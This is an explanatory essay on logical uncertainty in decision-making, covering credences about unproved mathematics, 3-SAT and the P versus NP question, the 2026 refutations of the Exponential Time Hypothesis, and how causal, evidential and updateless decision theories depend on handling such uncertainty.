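# Logical uncertainty in decision-making: whether every agent must handle it, and why updateless decision theory depends on it

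## What is logical uncertainty, and which theories of choice does it affect?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic or computation settles but that a reasoner has not worked out, such as whether a particular large number is prime. It differs from empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several logically possible worlds is the actual one. For example, someone may not know whether it rained in Lima this morning. Both matter to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice.

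Suppose a friend tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. A sensible onlooker has a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, of about 1/2 that the coin lies heads up. Now consider the 10^100th digit of pi. Nothing about it is random, but nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time, so most people would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. For a quick bet the two cases look alike, but heads and tails are both consistent with everything the onlooker knows, while only one of the ten digits is consistent with the definition of pi. The onlooker has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, whereas someone with enough time could rule out the nine wrong digits by calculation alone.

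According to the entry *Logical Uncertainty* on LessWrong, an online forum that carries much of the writing on this subject, uncertainty about a coin toss differs from uncertainty about mathematics in what people can imagine. They can easily imagine a world in which the coin fell the other way, but they find it hard to imagine one in which the mathematical facts are different. The difference isn't quite a matter of chance, because air currents and the movement of the thumb may have completely determined how the coin fell.

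Credences about mathematics can also change through thinking alone, without any experiment. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable first guess at the probability that a very large number N is prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Once the reasoner notices that N is odd, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115, because this rules out the even numbers, which make up half the candidates and include no large primes.

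Textbook probability theory rules out logical uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* lists the three standard axioms. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. Every tautology (a statement that logic alone makes true, such as "it is raining or it is not") has probability 1. If two statements are incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. If A logically implies B, then A is incompatible with not-B, so the probability of "A or not-B" is p(A) + 1 − p(B). That sum cannot exceed 1, so p(A) cannot exceed p(B). Anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including the theorem that gives the 10^100th digit of pi. The idealising assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

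There are two reasons for making this assumption. The first is that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, needs the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis, and LessWrong's entry notes that nobody can work this out without knowing what the hypothesis implies. An astronomer who wants to test a proposed orbit against tonight's sighting of a comet must first calculate where the orbit puts the comet tonight. The second is a betting argument, which Yuan traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that an agent whose credences break the probability axioms will accept some set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. This argument is weaker against a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who wants a guaranteed profit from someone who assigns 1/10 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi has to know the digit.

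A bettor also can't just assign a probability of 1/2 to "the digit is odd" and leave the rest of the decision procedure unchanged. LessWrong's entry shows why. One of the two parities, odd or even, is logically impossible, and in classical logic a contradiction implies any statement, including that the bettor will receive $1 billion. A bettor who gives the wrong parity a credence of 1/2 and follows that implication will value the bet at $500 million or more. This problem doesn't arise when supposing that a coin fell the other way, because that involves no contradiction.

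### 3-SAT and the P versus NP question

A digit of pi is a tidy example but an idle one. The standard example of a mathematical unknown with practical weight comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part "or" clauses joined by "and" can be made true. Here is a formula with four clauses and three variables, each of which may be true or false:

(a or b or c) and (not-a or b or c) and (a or not-b or c) and (not-a or not-b or not-c)

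Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments of true and false, and each clause rules out exactly one. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, the second when only a is true, the third when only b is true, and the fourth when all three are true. Four assignments remain, including the one where only c is true, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the four remaining patterns of "not" as clauses would rule out those assignments too and make the formula unsatisfiable.

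Trying every assignment in this way is called brute-force search, and n variables have 2^n possible assignments. Twenty variables give about a million, and a hundred give more than 10^30, which would take a machine testing a billion every second some 40 trillion years. Checking a single proposed assignment, however, takes one pass through the formula.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, the cube of the length is one million, while 2^100 is about 10^30. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*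 (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes 3-SAT as the prototype of the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, so the P versus NP question comes down to whether 3-SAT has such an algorithm.

Whether P equals NP is still an open question in December 2026. Even the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October takes more than polynomial time, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow also warns, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or might differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the formulas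 people care about in practice.

A finite search can settle whether a given formula is satisfiable, and the longest it could take can be calculated in advance. The same is true of the digit of pi, so the only obstacle in both cases is the amount of computation required. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT exists is a different kind of question, because it covers infinitely many programs and infinitely many formulas. A thousand failed programs do not show that the next one will fail, and a program that has answered quickly and correctly on every formula so far may be slow or wrong on a longer one. A machine could list every proof from the usual axioms of mathematics until it reached a proof or a refutation of P = NP, but nobody knows whether either is on the list, so no known search is guaranteed to settle the question.

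People still hold quite precise credences about whether P equals NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) relates that he had been 97 per cent confident that P differs from NP. He lowered that to 95 after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. If either answer is a theorem, the textbook axioms of probability permit only credences of 0 and 1, so all three of his numbers were mistakes, but it seems wrong to fault him for that.

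### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Credences guide choices through expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for passing and −8 for failing if she studies, and 5 for passing and −2 for failing if she doesn't. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study, even though, whether she passes or fails, she would prefer not to have studied. This calculation needs the probability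 that she passes *if* she studies, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes one should expect given that the act is performed. The value of an act A is the sum, over the possible states S, of Cr(S given A) × U(A and S), where U is utility and Cr(S given A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S, or how likely S is supposing one learned that the agent did A. The calculation is the same whether the act causes the state or is only a sign of it.

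Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they can be expected to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes evidence from causes using a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but does not cause it. A standard formulation, from David Lewis in 1981, defines a dependency hypothesis K as a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. The value of an act A is the sum, over all such hypotheses, of Cr(K) × U(A and K), where Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K and U is utility. Cr(K) does not vary with the act, because the agent has no causal influence over which dependency hypothesis is true.

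The two theories agree about the student, since studying does cause passing. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

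Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the forecast is right, the figure used in the textbook chapter. By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. Taking one box is worth more at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. CDT's formula does not depend on the accuracy, because the choice cannot change whether the million is in the box. If the agent's credence that it is there is q, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of q.

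Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich. They also imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both. Some causal decision theorists make a concession that matters for updateless decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they grant that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment comes.

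### Choosing a policy before looking

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it has observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent then takes the action that its chosen policy assigns to what it has observed. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that follows CDT or EDT instead revises its credences in light of its evidence and picks the best act by the revised credences.

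An example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows why it matters to compare whole policies. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently on seeing the other side. With two observations and two answers, there are four policies. "Always $20" pays $20, "always $10" pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing. An agent that compares these policies can easily pick "always $20". An agent that settles each answer separately could end up with $10 if it expects that it would say "$10" on the other side.

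Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), separates UDT from both older theories. Omega, an imaginary predictor who is always honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

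Under both CDT and EDT, the agent updates on tails, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. A UDT agent compares policies as they stood before the toss. Refusing is worth $0 and paying when asked is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so the agent pays, even though it knows that the coin came up tails and that the $10,000 will never arrive. The agent is "updateless" because it keeps the heads branch in the calculation after seeing tails. It still responds to what it sees, since its policy tells it to pay on tails and there is nothing to pay on heads.

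Nesov granted that paying seems absurd from the agent's position. But according to LessWrong's entry, even CDT and EDT agents, which refuse to pay, would see the value of agreeing to it if asked early enough. An EDT agent would promise to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell. A CDT agent would promise only before Omega examines it to make the prediction, because a later promise cannot cause a favourable prediction. (All this assumes that the agent is sure it is not a simulation that Omega is running to predict it. An agent that takes that possibility seriously can find reasons to pay under CDT, EDT or UDT.) An agent that would refuse now but would have agreed earlier has a reason to commit itself in advance, and UDT makes that commitment unnecessary.

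A drawback of UDT is that its choices depend heavily on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly the agents who would refuse to pay Omega. If the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. A UDT agent still decides by this comparison after Omega has appeared, because it never updates its prior.

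All three theories take credences as inputs, and the textbook account of credences assumes logical omniscience. The first question is therefore whether every agent must handle logical uncertainty, by finding some way to act on mathematics it has not worked out, whichever theory it follows. The second is whether UDT needs more from a solution to this problem than the other two theories do. There is some reason to suspect that it does, because a UDT agent compares policies by judging what would follow if its own program returned one action rather than another. What a program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, and the agent cannot yet know this one because it is still deciding.

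## Must every agent that makes decisions reason about unproved mathematics?

A courier planning a route and a bank choosing a cipher both face questions that a long enough calculation would settle. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the standard Bayesian theory of choice requires each of them to finish the calculation, however long it takes. Real agents can't, and from this comes an argument that every agent has to deal with logical uncertainty in some way:

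1. What an act leads to often depends on a mathematical fact.
2. Working out that fact can take more time, memory or money than the agent has.
3. The agent has to act anyway, because waiting and refusing have consequences too.
4. So whatever the agent does amounts to some treatment of the unknown fact. It behaves as if the fact were true, or false, or likely to some degree, or too doubtful to risk anything on.

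Suppose someone sells a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if a particular 3-SAT formula with 300 variables is satisfiable, and the offer closes in an hour. The formula has 2^300 possible assignments, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to check them all. An agent that cares only about its average winnings should buy the ticket if its credence that the formula is satisfiable is above 0.4. If it hasn't decided when the hour ends, the result is the same as if it had refused.

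In practice few people would use brute force, because programs called SAT solvers settle many large formulas quickly. But in a poll that William Gasarch reports in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, the complexity theorist Paul Beame called these programs "remarkably successful but also quite brittle" and said that they do badly even on some practical formulas that have short proofs. The example needs a formula that SAT solvers handle badly.

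The agent may still be able to estimate the ticket's value without testing any assignments. If it knows that the seller drew 1,700 clauses at random, it can reason that each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a given assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^1700, or about 2.6 × 10^−99. Multiplying by the number of assignments gives an expected 5 × 10^−9 satisfying assignments. The probability that at least one exists can't be higher than that, so the ticket is almost worthless. The agent can't use this shortcut if the formula instead encodes a question about a cipher.

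The argument shows that an agent must cope with unproved mathematics, but not that it must assign probabilities to it. An agent that buys the ticket might have a credence of 0.7 that the formula is satisfiable, or it might follow a rule of buying any ticket under $50 without assigning the formula a probability. Either way it copes with the unknown fact, in the sense that it does something whose success depends on that fact. The objections below do much more damage to the claim that agents must assign probabilities than to the claim that they must cope.

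### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the study of 3-SAT, a whole field acted on a mathematical claim that nobody had proved and that turned out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the time. Since 2^(cn) eventually exceeds any polynomial, ETH implies that P differs from NP. A stronger version, SETH, states that for every ε greater than 0 there is some clause length k at which no algorithm runs in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the possible improvement over brute force shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer.

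Researchers used both hypotheses as premises. One example is the problem of finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps, and Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that this method would be essentially the best possible if ETH were true. SETH gave a similar reason to think that finding two vectors at right angles in a large collection of n takes close to n^2 steps. Someone who believed these hypotheses had good reason to stop looking for faster algorithms, and that decision would rest on unproved mathematics.

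OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The O stands for an unstated constant factor. Brute force has n in the exponent, but here n is multiplied by log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For any constant c > 0, the exponent is therefore below cn once n is large enough, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier with no human input.

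The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, it is 6/8 when n is 2^64, about 18 billion billion variables, and reaches one half only when n is 2^256. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters how large an input must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the version that achieves the stated bound, the input must have 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the simpler version in the main text, it must have 2^(10^10) variables. The buyer of the $40 ticket therefore gains nothing from the refutation, and Fortnow predicts in a November post that no descendant of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers already in use.

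If ETH is false, P may or may not equal NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm would have to be vastly faster than OpenAI's. For a million variables, a running time of n^10 is about 2^200, while the new bound, again with a constant factor of 1, is about 2^970,000. The algorithm also doesn't bring the rest of NP under exponential time. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Gasarch has suggested replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this conjecture, which would still imply that P differs from NP.

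The news should nevertheless have moved people's credences a little. If P equals NP then ETH is false, so learning that ETH is false is some evidence that P equals NP. Suppose someone gave P = NP a credence of 3 per cent and was 90 per cent confident of ETH on the assumption that P differs from NP. Their credence that ETH was false was then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.127 before the refutation. Their new credence in P = NP, by Bayes' rule, is 0.03 / 0.127, or about 24 per cent. Aaronson started from the same 3 per cent but went only to 5. The same calculation would give 5 per cent if his confidence in ETH, supposing that P differs from NP, had been about 41 per cent. But he also learned that the algorithm that refuted ETH is nowhere near polynomial, and such a discovery isn't much more likely if P equals NP than if it doesn't.

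### What experts believe about P versus NP

Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his field three times on whether P equals NP. In *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002), 61 of 100 respondents thought that P differs from NP, 9 thought they are equal, 4 thought the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the question, and 22 gave no opinion. The share who thought that P differs from NP was 83 per cent in the poll published in 2012 and 88 per cent in the 2019 poll.

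Opinion hardened less than these figures suggest. The 2019 poll used an online form that pushed people to choose between yes and no, and all 124 of them did. Among people who took a side, the share who thought that P differs from NP was 87 per cent in 2002, 91 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019, which shows no clear trend. Gasarch also reports that 99 per cent of those who had thought seriously about the problem believed that P differs from NP, against 87 per cent of everyone else. Those percentages can only be a rough impression, because the totals imply that the first group can't have had many more than a dozen members, and a single dissenter would have been far more than 1 per cent of it.

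A head count is a poor measure of how confident each person is, but one question in the 2019 poll came closer. Gasarch asked those who believed that P differs from NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. Presumably they reasoned that one clever algorithm would be enough to prove P = NP and somebody could find it tomorrow, whereas a proof that P differs from NP has to rule out every possible algorithm and seemed very far off. Gasarch wrote that he would have switched too.

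In the 2002 poll, Stephen Fenner offered to bet $5,000 that nobody would solve the problem within five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets, and the last would run until 2042.

Nobody seems to have polled the field since the refutation of ETH, so the only evidence of current opinion comes from individuals. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he still believes P differs from NP and that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". His reason, which he grants is not a proof, is that he finds it hard to believe that one algorithm could find a solution in any mostly unstructured search space.

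Such opinions can rest on weak evidence. In 2002 Richard Karp, one of the founders of the theory of NP-completeness, said that the only supporting argument he could offer was that everyone who had tried to find a polynomial-time algorithm had failed. People had the same kind of evidence for ETH and for two conjectures about the time needed to find three numbers that sum to zero and to find the shortest paths through a network. Anthropic refuted both conjectures at about the same time as ETH. In a November 2026 dialogue on Computational Complexity, Fortnow teases Gasarch that three chapters of his new textbook are already obsolete. Of his four favourite hardness conjectures, Gasarch counted one as proved and three as refuted.

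However, in a draft he wrote about two years before the refutations, he had given another reason to believe that P differs from NP. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. He found this more persuasive than the failed attempts, and he regretted having no comparable argument for ETH. Beame made a similar distinction in the 2019 poll, calling it plausible that P differs from NP and SETH is false. The October refutations are therefore a reason to trust expert opinion less on conjectures about exact running times, but a weaker reason to doubt the consensus on P versus NP.

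### Thermostats, lookup tables and ideal agents

The argument from limited computation is meant to cover every agent, but a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has no beliefs about mathematical problems such as 3-SAT. Saying that its behaviour "amounts to some treatment" of the mathematics of heating a house doesn't help, because in that sense so does a brick's. A better reply narrows the claim to agents that choose their acts by working out what those acts would lead to. This excludes the thermostat but includes the engineer who chose 19 degrees, perhaps after giving up on an exact calculation of how the house loses heat.

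A lookup table is harder to dismiss, because it can give excellent answers. Suppose one lists 3-SAT formulas and whether each is satisfiable. It gives answers without calculating anything or representing any uncertainty. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, accepts that the best possible program for one fixed formula just prints the right answer, which somebody could have written into it. He concludes that uncertainty about mathematics only makes sense for a whole class of questions, where the agent's general method can be judged. A table for a whole class soon becomes too large to build. With 300 variables there are 35,640,800 different three-variable clauses, so a table that covered every formula would need 2^35,640,800 entries. Somebody would also have to work out the entries, and that person would have to reason about unproved mathematics.

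Other agents escape the argument because their inventors defined them to be logically omniscient. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the act with the highest expected reward. It is uncertain about which program is generating its observations but never about what a given program would output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a video-game player who sits outside the game and can hold all of it in his head. It contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to influence and therefore too small to hold an accurate model of it.

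No computer could run AIXI, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about agents that exist. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a limited agent should not treat AIXI as a standard to come as close to as possible, as its defenders might suggest. An agent may take a guaranteed payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. If nobody can predict that digit better than chance, a limited agent should take the 0.6. If the digit is 1, an omniscient agent would take the digit instead. The only advice a limited agent can get from the ideal theory is to calculate the digit.

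Logical omniscience also leads to a contradiction once the environment contains a description of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an agent with a fixed, non-random program chooses between two options. Option A gives a certain reward of 1/2. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the better option. It then knows what its own program will choose. If the program chooses A, the agent knows that B is worth 1, so it takes B. If the program chooses B, the agent knows that B is worth 0, so it takes A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

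The contradiction comes from combining complete knowledge with optimal choice, so a faster computer wouldn't remove it. An agent that doesn't know its own choice in advance avoids the contradiction. It can take A and collect 1/2, since it would never get more than 0 by taking B. Even an agent that is omniscient about everything except matters that depend on its own choice is logically uncertain about one important class of facts. Oesterheld and colleagues call their example extreme and unrealistic, but they add that ordinary games between reasoning players share its ingredients, since each player thinks about what the other will do and may profit from proving the other's prediction wrong.

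### Recasting the unknown as a question about a computer

Perhaps logical uncertainty is just a kind of empirical uncertainty. Instead of asking whether the formula is satisfiable, the agent could ask what a certain computer will print when it finishes checking. The computer is a physical object, so the textbook rules for credences apply. MacFie describes the general strategy of treating a mathematical unknown as information the agent has not yet observed, but doubts that there is always a valid way to do this.

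But the agent knows what program the computer is running. Suppose it also believes that the hardware makes an error once in a million runs. A logically omniscient agent would know whether the formula is satisfiable, so its credence in "yes" would be about 999,999 in a million if it is and about one in a million, the chance of an error, if it isn't. Doubts about the hardware therefore can't explain a credence of 0.4. Nearly all of that uncertainty must come from not knowing what a correct run of the program would print, and that depends on whether the formula is satisfiable.

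The recasting also works only if the computer finishes. No machine will complete a brute-force search through 300 variables, and no known program is sure to print the answer to P versus NP. The strategy can still provide evidence. An agent that has watched a solver print "yes" for 400 of the last 1,000 formulas from the same supplier has a decent reason to assign a credence of 0.4 to "yes" for the next one. It is then using an observed frequency as a guide to a mathematical fact, which helps it cope with logical uncertainty but does not remove it.

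### Choosing well without credences

The most serious objection is that agents must cope with unproved mathematics but don't need credences in mathematical claims to do it. This objection fits most naturally with the study of costly computation. In a model by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, a player chooses a program instead of an act, and the player's payoff depends on both the program's answer and how much computing it does. MacFie lists such models among several attempts by economists and computer scientists to build limits on reasoning into the theory of choice.

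Suppose a player will receive a formula and may answer "satisfiable", answer "unsatisfiable" or pass. A correct answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $10 and passing earns $1. A complete search costs $15 of computing time, and 80 per cent of the formulas the player will meet are unsatisfiable. A program that searches and answers correctly makes 10 − 15 = −$5 per formula. One that always passes makes $1. One that always answers "unsatisfiable", without reading the formula, makes an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6. This last program does best of the three, and its single instruction involves nothing that resembles a credence.

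So an agent can choose well without assigning a probability to any mathematical claim, and not every agent has to assign one. But the comparison of programs relied on the figure of 80 per cent, which depends on mathematics as well as on who supplies the formulas. Whoever compares the programs, whether the player or a designer beforehand, has to know or estimate that figure, and so has a credence about mathematics after all, in choosing a program. MacFie's theory has the same difficulty. He assumes that whoever is analysing the methods can always work out how good each one is, and he grants that this is not true but keeps the assumption because dropping it would start a regress. Trial and error needs no such estimate, because a player could try each program on a thousand formulas and keep the one that earned most. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a theory of this type, which requires only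 that an agent learn to do well over a long series of choices.

Another line of work infers an agent's beliefs from its choices. In 1999, the economist Barton Lipman proposed that the states an agent considers possible may include some that logic rules out, and he derived the agent's probabilities for those states from its preferences. If an agent buys the $40 ticket for an unsatisfiable formula, an observer could then describe it as giving some probability to an impossible state in which the formula is satisfiable. The agent chooses as if it assigned that probability, but it may not contain any such number.

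Even that description may not be unique. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) studies agents that overlook logical connections, and gives a test for whether an agent sees that one statement implies another. Let S be "the formula is satisfiable" and let T be "some assignment in which the first variable is true satisfies the formula". T implies S, so a ticket that pays if S *or* T is true is worth the same as a ticket on S alone. An agent that would pay extra for the combined ticket has missed the implication. The paper also proves that such combined tickets are indispensable. An observer who sees only bets on one statement at a time, such as the purchase of a ticket on a single formula, can never rule out that the agent is a perfect logician with odd opinions about probability.

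Some agents have no single credence for an observer to find. MacFie assumes that anyone can express uncertainty about a mathematical statement as one number, fixed by the bets they would accept. But an agent might buy the $100 ticket at any price up to $20, sell it at any price from $80 up, and do nothing in between. Its behaviour would fit every credence from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent may miss some good bets, but it isn't obviously irrational, and its caution could be wise if the seller might already know the answer. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin allow for something similar. If an agent wrongly thinks that a statement and its negation might both be true, a bet that pays different amounts on each has no definite value for it. Under one of their rules, the agent judges such a bet by its lowest possible value.

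When the outcome of an act depends on an unproved mathematical claim, an agent that follows CDT, EDT or UDT needs a credence in that claim, or something that can replace the credence in the expected utility formula.

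## How can a limited agent assign probabilities to mathematical claims?

Someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi will probably give a credence of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to show that such credences violate the probability axioms. The axioms require certainty about every theorem, so the credence would have to be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't.

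The betting argument gives the same result. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the digit is a 7. A reasoner whose credence is 0.1 will buy or sell the ticket for $10. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker can buy the ticket for $10 and collect $100, so the reasoner loses $90 in every logically possible world. If it isn't, the bookmaker can sell the reasoner a ticket and keep the $10. But the bookmaker has to know something about the digit to pick the right side.

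Now suppose another reasoner gives "it is a 7" a credence of 0.1 and "it is not a 7" a credence of 0.95. This reasoner will pay $105 for two tickets, one on each claim, that each pay $100 if the claim is true. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the bookmaker makes $5 without knowing anything about pi. Most attempts to repair the theory are meant to rule out this reasoner's credences while allowing those of the reasoner who merely hadn't computed a digit.

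Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility, pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected, without being able to prove it, that this would lead to a paradox. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber thinks it should be no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He complains that the theory treats these two ordinary kinds of ignorance very differently.

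Permitting credences between 0 and 1 isn't enough, because a reasoner who supposes something mathematically false can still derive any valuation from it, as happened with the $500 million bet on odd and even digits. A repair also has to limit what the reasoner concludes from a false supposition. People somehow manage this. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of mathematicians who, when asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, reply that there would be elliptic curves of a certain unexpected type, rather than that everything would follow.

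### Weaker standards of coherence

By the usual definition, a set of credences is coherent if no series of bets at the prices it implies would lose money in every possible state of the world. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting a state as possible for a person unless they know it is false. He allowed that someone may know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have never put the two together. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, all ten values are possible, so a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. Paying $105 for the pair of tickets is still a mistake for anyone who knows that exactly one of them will pay.

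Garber objects that defining coherence by what a person knows about logic leaves too little of the mathematics of probability intact, and that it builds the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory. For example, if A implies B, B must normally be at least as probable as A, but a person who hasn't noticed the implication could have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. Garrabrant and colleagues add that relaxing such rules until someone proves the implication doesn't determine what the credences should be before then. Hacking's standard allows a credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7", but it also allows 0.9 if the credences in the other nine digits add up to 0.1.

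Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal makes the limits on reasoning explicit. The reasoner works with a finite stock of sentences and has to respect only the logical connections it can derive within that stock. Suppose the stock contains the ten sentences that give the digit's possible values, and enough logic to show that exactly one is true. The ten credences must then add up to 1. The long calculation that would reveal the digit passes through sentences outside the stock, so the credences don't have to reflect its result. The proposal gives up a single standard for everyone, because somebody has to choose the stock, and credences that are coherent for one stock may become incoherent when the reasoner adds a sentence.

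The statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out the conflict between probability and limited reasoning by 1950, thought that probabilities could change through thought alone. For example, when a reasoner notices that a large number is odd, their credence that it is prime doubles. Garber examines a version of this idea, which he calls evolving probability. When the reasoner learns that a hypothesis h implies a piece of evidence e, they set the probability of e given h to 1 and adjust their other credences to bring them closer to coherence. Coherence becomes a goal for the end of inquiry, and a reasonable person's credences have to meet very few requirements before then.

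Garber finds that this rule gives too little guidance. Suppose the reasoner's credence in h is 0.4 and the credence in "h and e" is 0.3. After the reasoner learns that h implies e, the two credences must be equal. The reasoner can lower the credence in h to 0.3, keep it at 0.4 and raise the other to match, or raise both to 0.5. The rule permits all three, so learning the implication may lower the credence in h, raise it or leave it unchanged. Garber is also uneasy that people would update by Bayes' rule when they learn from experiments but by this much looser rule when they learn from logic.

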